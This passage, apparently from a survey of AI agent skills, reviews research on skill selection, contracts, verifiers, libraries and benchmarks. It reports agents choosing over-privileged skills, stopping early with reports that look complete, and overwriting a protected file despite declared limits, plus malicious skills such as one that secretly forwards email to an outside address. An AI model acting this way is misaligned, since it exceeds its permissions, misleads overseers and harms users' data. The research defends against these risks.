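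Han and colleagues tested whether models avoid unnecessary skill calls, using 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't need its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to do worst on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made most of the unnecessary calls on which the models differed. These models seem to have a lower implicit threshold for calling a skill, which would improve their results in the table above and worsen them here.

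An author can narrow a skill by stating when not to use it, but this can backfire in an embedding-based system. A description that ends "not for supplier invoices" contains the words "supplier invoices", so it may score highly when someone asks about them. *SkillAxe* (2026) describes a test for this problem. The test extracts the phrases for when a skill should and shouldn't activate, and represents each phrase together with its sentence, because the same phrase can appear in both roles.

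After an agent correctly activates a skill, it still has to work out which parts fit the task at hand. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition.

### Several skills that all apply

Each skill has its own *C*, and the four-part definition gives no way to rank two skills whose conditions both return 1. For example, an agent might be able to find this month's receipts with either a skill that reads a single receipts folder or one that manages every file on the computer. A sensible rule would be to choose the least powerful skill that can do the job, but a SKILL.md description has no field for power, so the host model has to infer it.

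In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the least powerful skill that can handle a request by default, without being told to. They wrote 60 skills for email, online shopping and file management, assigned each to one of five privilege levels, and made many requests solvable with either a narrow or a broad skill. Ten models saw the descriptions, but not the levels, and chose one skill for each of 600 requests. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and in most failures the model chose a more powerful skill than the request needed. An explicit instruction to choose the least powerful skill might improve the results considerably.

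Skills overlap more as a library grows. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured selection accuracy with up to 200 synthetic skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% with 200. The fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini gives roughly 72% at 50 skills, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200, which looks more gradual than the phase transition Li describes.

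Similarity between skills seems to matter more than their number. With 20 distinct skills, both models were always right. When Li kept the total at 20 but paired each skill with a lookalike, such as one for sums and one for averages, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. In the main experiment, larger libraries also had more skills that resembled each other, since all 200 skills came from 40 categories.

Han and colleagues tested newer models with real skills and found a different pattern. Performance fell when the number of installed skills rose from 1 to 10, but changed little from 10 to 30. In most failures, the model called no skill, and it rarely chose the wrong one. Differences between the tests explain part of the contrast with Li's results. Li told the models to reply with only a skill's identifier, so they couldn't decline to choose one. Han and colleagues also stopped at 30 skills, where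 Li's models were still doing fairly well.

In much larger libraries, short descriptions may not contain enough information. Lee and colleagues cite a benchmark of 80,000 skills on which hiding the full instructions from the search system cut its accuracy by 37 to 44 percentage points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the retriever, the length of the descriptions and how distinct the skills are. Li's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many skills a current agent can handle, though sorting a library into categories, as Li suggests, may well help at any size.

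### Fit is not permission

An agent selects a skill based on a description that the skill's author wrote. An inaccurate description can lead the agent to choose that skill over a better one, and Jiang and colleagues list tampering with descriptions as the primary risk of loading skills this way. Selection can also lead to harm even when every description is accurate.

*C* tests only whether a skill fits the task. Whether the task is permitted depends on other things, such as who is asking, whose information is involved, where it will go and what its owner agreed to. If someone asks the agent to send a colleague's clinic bill to the whole team, the posting skill fits the task whether or not the colleague agreed. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because this request may match the skill's description better than many harmless ones. Researchers have tested what agents do when a harmful request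 comes with a well-matched skill.

A skill's author could add "only with the owner's approval" to its description. In an embedding search, those words would barely change the score, and for a host model they would be one more sentence to consider. In a STRIPS-style system, `approved(r)` could be a precondition, and the program would not run the skill unless it was true. Someone would still have to decide when it is true, and the runtime would have to prevent the model from declaring it true on its own.

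An agent is right to select both the expenses skill and the posting skill for the original request, but neither skill's condition covers whether anything from the receipts may appear in the post.

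## How a skill runs, stops and returns a result

For each of the first three steps of the expenses skill, the host model reads an instruction, chooses tool calls to carry it out and makes them. Step 4 points to a program instead, so the model requests one command, and the computer runs `add_totals.py` and returns the total. These two kinds of procedure fail in different ways.

### Forms of procedure

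Jiang and colleagues allow *π* to be a prompt, a program, a trained controller or a combination of these. Its form determines what carries out the steps, and therefore how similar its runs are.

| Form | Example | What carries it out | How predictable it is | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | "Read each receipt and note its date, amount and category" | The host model, which interprets the text and chooses tool calls | Varies between models and between runs | Run many sample tasks and score the results |
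| Code | `add_totals.py` | An ordinary interpreter | Same output for the same input, unless the code depends on a clock or an outside service | Give it known inputs and compare the outputs |
| Fixed sequence of tool calls | Open seven named files, then run the script | The runtime, which replays the calls in order | The order never changes, but the results depend on what the files contain | Replay it in a copy of the environment |
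| Trained policy | A small model that clicks through a hotel's website to download bills | A neural network, which outputs one action at a time | Fairly steady on familiar screens, hard to foresee on new ones | Measure success over many attempts, because there are no written steps to inspect |
| Mixture | The whole expenses skill | The host model and an interpreter | About as predictable as its least predictable step | Test the code alone, then the whole skill |

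A fixed sequence breaks easily, although it looks like the safest of these. A sequence recorded in March, when there were seven receipts, will still open only seven files in April, when there are nine. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. In one successful run the agent finds a book after searching two drawers, a desk and a bed, and in another it finds a mug after searching two shelves and two drawers. Neither recording would help it find a third object somewhere else. But both runs follow the same loop, in which the agent goes to the next place, opens it if it opens, and stops when it finds the object. The SKILL-DISCO system looks for such loops across many successful runs and turns them into Python functions.

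Merging procedures across runs mattered more than converting them to code. When Guo and colleagues made skills from each run separately, they got 43 overlapping skills, and agents succeeded in only 53.0% of tasks, compared with 96.3% with no skills. With the merged procedures left as text, agents completed 130 of 134 tasks, slightly fewer than the 133 they completed with the Python version. The clearer benefit of code was that the full procedure no longer had to stay in the context window during every task.

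### When the text and the script disagree

A skill's instructions can also contradict its code. Suppose SKILL.md describes `add_totals.py` as converting foreign currencies, but the script only adds up numbers. A dinner for 4,000 yen and a taxi for £60 would then come to £4,060. Nothing in the skill format would catch this error. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no mechanism even verifies that a skill's instructions match its description.

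Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 such contradictions. About two thirds of the skills had at least one, as did 85.8% of the skills from GitHub that included scripts or other resources. For example, one skill for drawing charts requires the agent to sort the data first, but its example script doesn't sort it.

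To find out how much this matters in use, they built 49 tasks, each of which led the agent through one known contradiction. Three models attempted every task without the skill, with the flawed skill and with a minimally repaired version. Scores are the share of automatic checks that the agent's output passed:

| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Runs that followed the flaw into failure |
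|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% |

A flawed skill was still much better than none. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. DeepSeek triggered the flaw and still passed the relevant checks in 56% of its runs, compared with 27% for Haiku. Fan and colleagues stress that the models rank in the same order in the last column as in their gains from repair. This is nearly true by definition, because a run counts as following the flaw only if the relevant check fails with the flawed skill and passes with the repaired one. The percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, since the tasks put the flaw on the most direct path and made workarounds laborious.

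The most harmful type of flaw was text describing something the code didn't do, which accounted for 41 of the 97 runs that failed because the agent followed a flaw. When text and code described the same behaviour differently, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases, plausibly because a model that reads both versions can see the conflict. A script that is missing a currency conversion, by contrast, still runs and returns a number without an error message.

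Fan and colleagues mostly left out the opposite case, code that does more than the text mentions, because they consider it typically benign. That may be right if the concern is accuracy, but this case matters most to a reviewer worried about private data. For example, an `add_totals.py` script could also upload the totals. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats such extra behaviour as one of three types of mismatch, along with promised behaviour that is missing and behaviour that conflicts with the promise. One package in its benchmark is described as synchronising email, but it scans local email files and forwards them to an outside address.

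Their detector uses a language model and program analysis to list what a package declares and what it implements. A short promise such as "synchronises email" may correspond to five connected steps in the code, so the detector links related steps into graphs instead of comparing the lists line by line. It then searches each graph for a counterpart to every behaviour in the other. On 633 skills, it caught 89.0% of the inconsistent packages, and 86.9% of the packages it flagged were inconsistent. It was much weaker at locating individual mismatches. It found 58.1% of them, and 67.6% of its findings were correct. A reviewer could use it to choose which packages to open but would still have to search them for the mismatches. The detector would also treat a skill that forwards email to a stranger as consistent if the skill declared this openly.

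### Knowing when to stop

Suppose a scheduler starts the expenses skill on the first of the month and passes the total to a payment program. Since *T* covers failure as well as success, the skill needs to report to the scheduler why it stopped as well as when.

A SKILL.md package usually has no termination condition (*T*), so the skill ends when the model decides to write an answer instead of requesting another tool call.

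The model can stop too early or too late. It might read six of nine receipts and write a report that looks complete, or it might keep rereading an unreadable scan until it runs out of budget. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, between 15% and 30% of runs hit the budget limit, depending on the model and the version of the skill. A caller that treated every stop as a success would reimburse an incomplete report. A skill's author can add "check that every receipt is included before finishing", but *Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a paragraph of text doesn't let the runtime block a premature answer.

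Models also write poor stopping points into the skills they create. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ContractSkill*, had two models write a skill for each of a set of web tasks and then use it. With their own skills, the models took about two steps per task, compared with 12.6 and 9.4 steps without skills. They also succeeded less often:

| Model | No skill | Self-written skill | Repaired contract |
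|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.5% |

Lu and colleagues inspected the failures and found wrong page elements, missing preconditions and premature stop conditions. One skill found the right post but stopped before clicking on it or giving an answer.

The last column comes from their remedy, which converts the draft into an explicit contract with preconditions, a check after every step, postconditions, recovery rules and termination checks. A program tests these against the web page's address, visible text and form values. If a check fails, the program reports the step and one of five error codes, such as a missing page element, an action that didn't have its expected result, or an agent stuck in a loop. The repair then changes only the part that failed. For the moon skill, it added the two missing steps and left the rest unchanged.

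The exact gains are uncertain because none of the six success rates corresponds to a whole number of successes in the 300 evaluations that the paper describes. All six would fit 64 tasks, so the test may have been smaller than stated. A separate test on simpler web pages gives better evidence about the cause, and it suggests that a second chance alone wasn't enough. In that test, the repaired contracts reached 77.5% and 81.0%, while models that could rewrite their skills freely after a failure reached 62.0% and 60.5%.

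Some of what a skill adds to a session can remain after the skill stops. In Claude Code, a skill can approve certain commands in advance. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approval lasts only for the turn in which the agent invokes the skill, while the skill's instructions can stay in the context afterwards.

### An interface for the expenses skill

The expenses skill currently has the minimum interface, a name and a description. Neither tells the scheduler how to specify a month or what will come back. Typed parameters and a typed return value supply both:

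```yaml
name: expenses
params:
  month: year and month, such as 2026-11
returns:
  status: complete, partial or failed
  total: amount in pounds
  lines: list of (file, date, category, amount)
  rejected: list of file names
```

Software can now reject "last month" as an argument before the agent opens any receipts, and the payment program can read `total` without interpreting prose. The `status` field shows whether the run finished the report or stopped without finishing it.

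The types would still accept a report that covers six of nine receipts and calls itself complete. Preconditions and postconditions turn the interface into a skill contract:

```yaml
preconditions:
  - the receipts folder exists and is readable
  - the month is not in the future
postconditions:
  - every receipt for the month appears once, in lines or in rejected
  - total equals the sum of the amounts in lines
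```

In general, whenever an input *x* satisfies the preconditions, the result *y* must satisfy the postconditions:

*Pre(x) = 1 ⇒ Post(x, y) = 1*

If the folder holds nine receipts, a program can confirm that seven lines and two rejections account for all of them, and it can redo the addition. But if the model reads £18 as £13, both postconditions still hold even though the total is wrong. They test only whether the report is internally consistent. To test whether the amounts are right, someone or something has to look at the receipts again.

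Declared side effects complete the contract:

```yaml
effects:
  reads: receipts folder, references/travel-policy.md
  writes: reports folder
  network: none
```

This part helps a reviewer most, provided the runtime enforces it. Xia and colleagues tested a comparable declaration in Deep Agents, an open-source agent runtime. Their test skill contained a script that could either add up a report or overwrite a protected file, and a scripted stand-in for the model proposed the commands. They tried the skill with two declarations of permitted tools. Both appeared in the model's prompt, but neither changed what the agent could do. With either declaration, the script overwrote the protected file until the testers required approval for every shell command. In that runtime, `network: none` would be only a promise by the author. Enforcing such limits requires a separate permission system.

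Compare the finished contract with what one could state about `read_file`:

| | `read_file` | `expenses` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A path | A month |
| Output | Text | Status, total, lines and rejected files |
| Before the call | The file exists | The folder is readable and the month is not in the future |
| After the call | The text matches the file | Every receipt appears once and the sum is right |
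| Effects | Reads one file | Reads many files and writes a report |
| What a program can check | Everything, by comparing the text with the file | Counts and sums, but not whether a hotel breakfast belongs under meals |

The JSON definition of `read_file` covers only its name, purpose and input. The rest of that column is too obvious to need writing down. Guo and colleagues define every basic action as having preconditions and postconditions, so skills aren't the only things that can have contracts. But without a contract, a skill leaves much more unstated than a basic action does, and no program can check some of what it leaves out.

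### Checks before, during and after a run

A skill's contract has no effect until something checks it. Recent systems check contracts at different points in a skill's lifecycle, which affects both the problems they can detect and the overhead they add.

SKILL-DISCO tests a skill before it enters the library. For each procedure that recurs across successful runs, a language model writes a specification with typed parameters, a structured return type, preconditions, postconditions and declared side effects. It then writes a Python function to meet that specification. The system tries the function on tasks set aside for testing and checks that the function runs without errors, satisfies its postconditions and saves the agent some actions. If the function still fails after several rewrites, the system discards it.

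On ALFWorld, these functions raised the success rate of an agent that reasons in ordinary language from 82.0% to 92.4% and cut its average number of turns from 19.3 to 8.8. On WebArena, a test on realistic websites, success rose from 23.9% to 29.1%. The functions also helped other models. Skills that GPT-4o had produced raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 54.5% to 98.5% on ALFWorld.

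Although every skill had passed the entry test, 21.5% of skill calls on WebArena failed with an execution error, compared with none on ALFWorld. An earlier method that makes skills from single runs had error rates of 33.9% on WebArena and 75.3% on ALFWorld. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a capable model to write the code, successful runs to learn from, and tasks with a repeatable structure. It also made each WebArena task about 5% more expensive, even though tasks took fewer turns.

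*Formal Skill* builds the checks into the run. Each skill has a small record of its progress and hooks that run before and after each model call and tool call. The paper's main example, a skill for repairing code, has four phases: reproduce the bug, patch it, verify the patch and report. In the first phase, the model is shown only the tool for collecting evidence. If verification fails, the record returns to the patch phase. If the model tries to finish early, a hook blocks it until verification has passed and the required files exist. An expenses skill built this way could block the model from finishing until the number of lines plus the number of rejections equaled the number of receipts.

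Zhang and colleagues tested FairyClaw, the runtime they built for such skills, against five others on 75 tasks:

| | Average score | Rank out of six | Tokens per task | Lowest among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.4 | 0.746 | 1 | 46,800 | 80,400 |
| With Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.635 | 4 | 51,200 | 64,800 |

The lead in the first row is only 0.002, so it is weak evidence that hooks make agents more successful. The token saving is large, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the design of the skills because they had switched off FairyClaw's feature for compressing long histories. But the six runtimes differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes no version of FairyClaw that uses ordinary written skills, so the saving may have several causes.

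The paper acknowledges that someone has to write schemas, Python code and sometimes the rules for moving between phases, whereas a SKILL.md author only has to write instructions. It suggests that a language model could translate a SKILL.md file into these parts. That seems feasible, but the resulting code might not match the text it was translated from.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-V*, test a skill's contract after each training run and use the result to improve the contract. Each skill has a rubric, a list of criteria that a program can check against what happened. If *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *mⱼ* is 1 when the run meets it and 0 otherwise, the run's score is

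*q = Σ wⱼmⱼ / Σ wⱼ*

A run passes if its score *q* is at least 0.7 and it meets every hard criterion. Suppose the expenses rubric has a hard criterion that the agent opens every receipt (weight 1), and soft criteria that it runs `add_totals.py` (0.6) and checks the travel policy for hotel bills (0.4). An agent that skips only the travel policy scores 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 and passes. One that also adds the totals without running the script scores 1 / 2 = 0.5 and fails. An agent that misses a single receipt fails regardless of its score. When several skills apply to a task, the score covers the criteria of all of them.

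The checks use only the agent's actions and observations, not its reasoning, so an agent can't satisfy the first criterion just by planning to open every receipt.

The system then compares the rubric's verdict with the task's actual outcome. In one case, the rubric for a quantity-tracking skill passed a run in which the agent had collected one object when the task required two, so the system added a counter for distinct objects. In another, a rubric failed a successful run because it treated two identical actions in a row as a sign of being stuck, so the system raised the limit to three. The system accepts a revision only if the new rubric predicts the outcomes of stored runs at least as well as the old one.

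Ma and colleagues report that Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld and 85.9% in WebShop, an online shopping test. The best competing method reached 97.5% and 82.9%, but it kept 5,000 skills for ALFWorld, while Skill-V kept about 200. Part of Skill-V's result comes from training the model. After training, the same model scored 78.6% on ALFWorld with no skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the revised one. The test on past runs seems to have been essential, because without it the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10 and success fell to 75.0%. Adding new skills without revising the old ones led to a lower success rate (68.8%) than leaving the library unchanged (73.4%).

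This method needs to know whether each task succeeded. In a game that is known immediately, but for an expenses report it may not be known until an accountant sends a correction three weeks later. Ma and colleagues list other limits. The criteria cover only text, so visual tasks would need new kinds of check. Old runs may be misleading if the environment's rules change. The system also never deletes a skill, so it can only restrict the use of a strategy that was wrong from the start.

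### Trusting the verifier

These systems share a structure that Xia and colleagues call the Verifiable Skill Contract, one of ten patterns in their reference architecture for agents that use skills (first released in June 2026 and since revised). A skill comes with criteria, a verifier separate from the agent tests them against evidence, and the outcome is one of a few fixed values, such as passed, failed, inconclusive or verifier error. Other software can then use that value to choose its next step. The payment program, for instance, would pay only after "passed". The last two values are useful because a system with only "passed" and "failed" would have to record a verifier crash as one or the other, even though a crash gives no information about the report.

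Xia and colleagues describe several tensions in checking whether a skill has succeeded. Loose criteria give little assurance, while strict ones reject sensible behaviour that their author didn't foresee. If the rubric requires `add_totals.py`, an agent that notices a bug in the script and adds up the receipts another way will be marked down. An independent verifier stops the agent from declaring its own success, but someone has to maintain the verifier, keep its version in step with the skill, and trust it. A faulty verifier may do more harm than having none, because people stop checking the reports it passes.

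Few products so far verify a skill's results against criteria specific to that skill. Xia and colleagues looked for this kind of verification in the documentation for eight systems in October 2026. They found it in two, Claude Code and Codex, both of which offer it as an optional workflow that tests a skill in dedicated evaluation runs. Three other systems had part of what was needed, and the documentation for the remaining three didn't establish any of it. The eight were picked for variety, so the counts don't show how common such verification is across the market. Still, a user who installs the expenses skill today will most likely get its results without any independent check.

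### Where the result may go

Even with a perfect verifier, a user would learn only whether the report is correct. The skill's contract, like those in *ContractSkill*, *SKILL-DISCO*, *Formal Skill* and Skill-V, covers what must hold before the skill runs and when it stops. None of these contracts has a field for what the output may later be used for or who else in the session may read it. Ma and colleagues mention safety requirements as a possible extension of their contracts but leave them to future work.

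Skill-V comes closest, because its rubrics can list forbidden behaviour and cover the whole run, including actions that the agent takes for other reasons. A rubric could forbid any message that contains a card number, for example. But the checks look for set words, text patterns and, in ALFWorld, sequences or counts of events. They would catch a card number copied into a post but miss private information in ordinary words, such as "Sam was at the clinic again on Tuesday". They also run after the task has ended, so they can't stop the message from being sent.

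The expenses skill's return type specifies a total, some lines and a list of file names, but it doesn't by itself limit what reaches the next skill. In an ordinary session, both skills share one context window, so the model still has the full text of every receipt when it writes the team update. The limit holds only if the expenses skill runs elsewhere, such as in a separate session that passes back just the result. FairyClaw can delegate work to such sub-sessions.

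Separation would keep the card numbers out of reach, but the report still has to go to someone. It might include the line "12 November, medical, £80", which the finance department needs but the rest of the team shouldn't see. If the agent includes that line in its update, the expenses skill has still met its contract, because every receipt appears once and the total is right. The posting skill has also met its contract if that contract requires only a valid destination, some text to send and confirmation of delivery.

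## Skill libraries: storing, relating and improving skills

A contract covers one skill at a time, and a folder containing both the expenses skill and the posting skill records nothing about how they fit together. A skill library can keep that information alongside the skills. Formally, a library is a pair

*L = (Σ, E)*

where *Σ* is the set of skills and *E* is the set of typed relations between them. A relation might state, for instance, that skill *s* produces something that skill *s′* needs. A plain folder of SKILL.md packages usually has an empty *E*, so the host model has to work out the connections afresh in every session.

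### How SkillOps maintains a library

*SkillOps* presents a system of the same name that keeps a library in working order as people add, patch and reuse skills. It describes each skill by five parts:

| Part | In the expenses skill | Closest part of *(C, π, T, R)* |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The receipts folder is readable | *C* |
| Operation | Reading, sorting and adding up receipts | *π* |
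| Artifact | A report of a stated type | The return type in *R* |
| Validator | A check that every receipt appears once | None |
| Known failures | Blurry scans, receipts in yen | None |

There is no termination condition. The validator partly makes up for this, but it can only judge an artifact that already exists.

Four types of relation connect the skills:

| Relation | When it holds | Example |
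|---|---|---|
| Dependency | *s* produces something that *s′* needs before it can start | A reimbursement skill needs the expenses report |
| Compatibility | The type of output from *s* matches the input that *s′* expects | Both use the same report format |
| Redundancy | Both skills have the same preconditions and produce the same artifact | Two copies of the expenses skill |
| Alternative | Both skills pursue the same goal by different operations | One reads scanned receipts, the other reads card statements |

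A skill can depend on another skill's output even when the two use different formats. The reimbursement skill may need the expenses skill's report as a spreadsheet, for example, while the expenses skill returns text. SkillOps then inserts an adapter, a small step that converts the text into a spreadsheet.

Compatibility means only that the types match. If the posting skill accepts any text, a text version of the expenses report, including the clinic bill, is compatible with it. None of the four relations records that an agent should keep two skills apart. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, SkillDAG, that records conflicts between skills and lets agents update the graph from experience.

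To decide which skills need attention, SkillOps gives each one a health score. With equal weights that add up to 1, the score is

*h(s) = (u + (1 − r) + c + (1 − f) + (1 − g)) / 5*

Here *u* is the share of recent calls that used the skill successfully, *r* reflects how many duplicates it has, *c* is the share of its dependencies that are also compatible, and *f* is its failure rate. The last term, *g*, is 1 if the skill has no validator and 0 if it has one. An expenses skill with *u* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, no duplicates, no incompatible dependencies and no validator scores 0.76. Adding a validator raises the score to 0.96, even if the validator checks nothing useful.

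A fault in one skill can also spoil the output of skills that depend on it, so SkillOps passes risk along the dependencies:

*risk(s) = (1 − α) × own(s) + α × max risk(s′)*

The term *own(s)* is the risk from the skill's own record, the maximum covers every skill *s′* that feeds into *s*, and *α* sets how much risk carries over. If the expenses skill has an own risk of 0.1 and relies on a currency skill with a risk of 0.8, then with *α* = 0.5 its risk becomes 0.45. A skill's score therefore depends partly on the skills that feed into it, though it measures the risk of failure, not harm.

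SkillOps maintains a skill library through a few typed actions: it merges duplicates, repairs skills that keep failing, retires little-used skills that have a duplicate, and adds missing validators and adapters. It does nearly all of this with fixed rules. For example, it repairs a skill with a missing script by copying the script from another skill with the same text. One pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second. But SkillOps recognises duplicates by identical text, so it would miss two expenses skills that give the same instructions in different words.

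The experiment used 185 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agents planned without acting, and a plan succeeded only if its sequence of high-level actions exactly matched the reference answer. With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of tasks. A language model that ranked the skills and planned from its ranking reached 70.6%, a search-based agent 58.2%, and an agent that received the whole library as text 12.8%.

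Much of this lead seems to come from information about the tasks. When the language-model planner received the same structured task details as SkillOps, both scored 79.5%. Without those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%, a difference of 12 tasks.

The library probably mattered less than the planner that used it. The library's skills came from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks such as analysing financial filings, so they seem unlikely to help with household chores. Removing the planner cut success to 15.7%, while removing maintenance cut it only to 71.9%. When seven other agents switched from the raw library to a maintained one, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points.

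Maintenance may help more in a neglected library. As the library grew to 2,000 skills, many of them deliberately damaged, SkillOps kept a success rate of about 80%, while the search-based agent's fell from 43.4% to 35.9%. But the search-based agent lacked the task details in that test. In another run, it had them, and its success rate rose from 58.2% to 69.4% as the library grew.

### The life of a skill

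SkillOps maintains existing skills, while Jiang and colleagues divide a skill's life, from its beginnings, into seven stages. In discovery, the agent or its user notices a recurring task, such as a monthly expenses report. Practice means trying a procedure on several months' reports and correcting mistakes, such as a hotel breakfast filed under the wrong category. Distillation turns the records of these runs into a short general procedure, without details such as one month's file names. Storage adds a description, a version number and an index entry.

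During retrieval and composition in April, the agent finds the skill and perhaps combines it with a currency skill. During execution, it runs the skill within limits on permissions and resources. In the last stage, evaluation and update, the skill might be revised after a correction from the accountant, or retired because of a new accounting system.

Skills often return to earlier stages. A skill that performs badly goes back to the practice stage, and one that searches repeatedly fail to find needs a better index entry. Badhe and colleagues use nine stages instead of seven, including security governance, which Jiang and colleagues discuss separately from the cycle.

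Bi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories*, propose extracting skills from existing software rather than from an agent's own experience. A search model matches pieces of code to task descriptions. A piece qualifies if it solves a recurring problem, works, took expertise to discover and can adapt to other settings. In their example, a system that makes videos about scientific theorems yields a skill for planning and animating proofs. They report that generated videos improved learning by 40%, but that figure is for one of the original systems, not for a skill extracted from it.

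A system can test a new skill before storing it. Badhe and colleagues compare 19 systems for creating skills. Eleven of them run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the expected results. Four rely only on a language model's judgement, and two have no check. Badhe and colleagues consider language models weak judges because they often overlook subtle errors and hidden malicious instructions in packages with several files.

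### Who writes skills and how they spread

Jiang and colleagues also sort skill systems into seven design patterns, such as libraries that grow by themselves and skills that write other skills. Three questions capture most of the differences that matter for a library:

| Question | Common answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the skill? | A person, an agent working from its own runs, or another skill | Whether anyone can answer for mistakes, and whether errors spread to later skills |
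| How does the agent load it? | The model reads a description and then the instructions, or the runtime executes it as code | How many tokens it uses and how predictable its runs are |
| How does it reach the agent? | From the agent's own library, a shared library or a public registry | Who can change it and how far a bad version travels |

An agent can combine these options freely. For example, it might write a skill from its own runs, store it as code and then publish it. Jiang and colleagues found that the typical system used two of their seven patterns, while Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, each used four.

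Jiang and colleagues ended their search for agent systems in February 2025, with SkillsBench as the only later exception. Anthropic introduced SKILL.md packages eight months after the search ended. So although Jiang and colleagues discuss Claude Code and OpenClaw, most of the systems they drew their patterns from date from before people routinely downloaded skills.

Public registries have grown quickly since then. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, reached 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch. Cheng and colleagues counted 76,780 records there on August 20, 2026. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills across GitHub, marketplaces and partner collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower.

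Many of these skills get little use or are poorly made. Cheng and colleagues collected 113,972 complete skill records from ClawHub and a second site, and 43% had fewer than 100 downloads. Li and colleagues scored skills on completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average score was 6.2 out of 12. Some skills in public registries are also malicious.

### How skills work together

Because *π* can call other skills, authors can build skills in layers. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a skill for deploying a web application calls skills for setting up the database, configuring the server and running tests, and these call smaller skills. When the author specifies these calls in advance, a reviewer can find them by reading the skill.

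A planner can instead choose a sequence when a task arrives. SkillOps looks for the path *p = (s₁, …, sₙ)* with the highest total relevance to the goal *g*,

*rel(s₁, g) + … + rel(sₙ, g)*

and allows a step from one skill to the next only if the two have both a dependency and matching types. Nobody wrote this path down beforehand, but it exists before the agent acts, so software can inspect it and insert a validator where one is missing.

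Many sessions have no such plan. When the host model loads the expenses skill and later the posting skill, neither calls the other, and the library may record no relation between them. Their only link is the shared context window. This still counts as composition, even though no author or planner intended it.

Explicit links between skills can improve an agent's work. Cheng and colleagues tested agents on 41 SkillsBench tasks that each came with at least three skills. They kept the skills the same and varied the instructions for organising them. Agents received either no such instructions, an order of use, a plan with an objective for each stage, or a graph showing which intermediate results each step needed. Agents did better with the staged plan or the graph than with the order alone, in all three combinations of model and agent software.

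The graph's further advantage over the staged plan came mainly from 11 tasks with five or six skills, where it ranged from 3.03 to 12.12 percentage points. That is one to four extra successes in 33 runs, which is weak evidence for graphs in particular. The more general result, that agents benefit from knowing what each stage is for, seems more reliable.

### Whether skills help

Most of the evidence on how useful skills are comes from SkillsBench. Jiang and colleagues cite its February 2026 version, which had 86 tasks and 7,308 runs. Curated skills, which people had written and selected for the tasks, raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The gain from curated skills was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering.

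The latest version has 87 tasks. Each one runs in its own container with fixed data, and a program checks whether the result passes. The agent attempts every task three times without skills and three times with the task's curated skills available, but the instructions never specify which skill to use. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

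The gain still differs between domains, though less dramatically than before:

| Domain | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
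| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training contained few examples of the procedure. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without skills, they mostly improvised a statistical method and passed in 1.9% of runs. With a curated skill that named the method the US Geological Survey uses and the code to call, they passed in 68.5%.

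These averages are better than an ordinary user should expect. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark favours tasks where skills matter. Its skills also averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) further object, in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, that SkillsBench pairs its tasks with skills that almost spell out the solution, citing a flooding task as an example. Li and colleagues did screen skills for leaked answers, such as task-specific file names and expected outputs. That screening would catch a copied answer but might miss a skill that contains every step needed to reach it.

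To see what happens under more ordinary conditions, Liu and colleagues gathered 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks with progressively less help:

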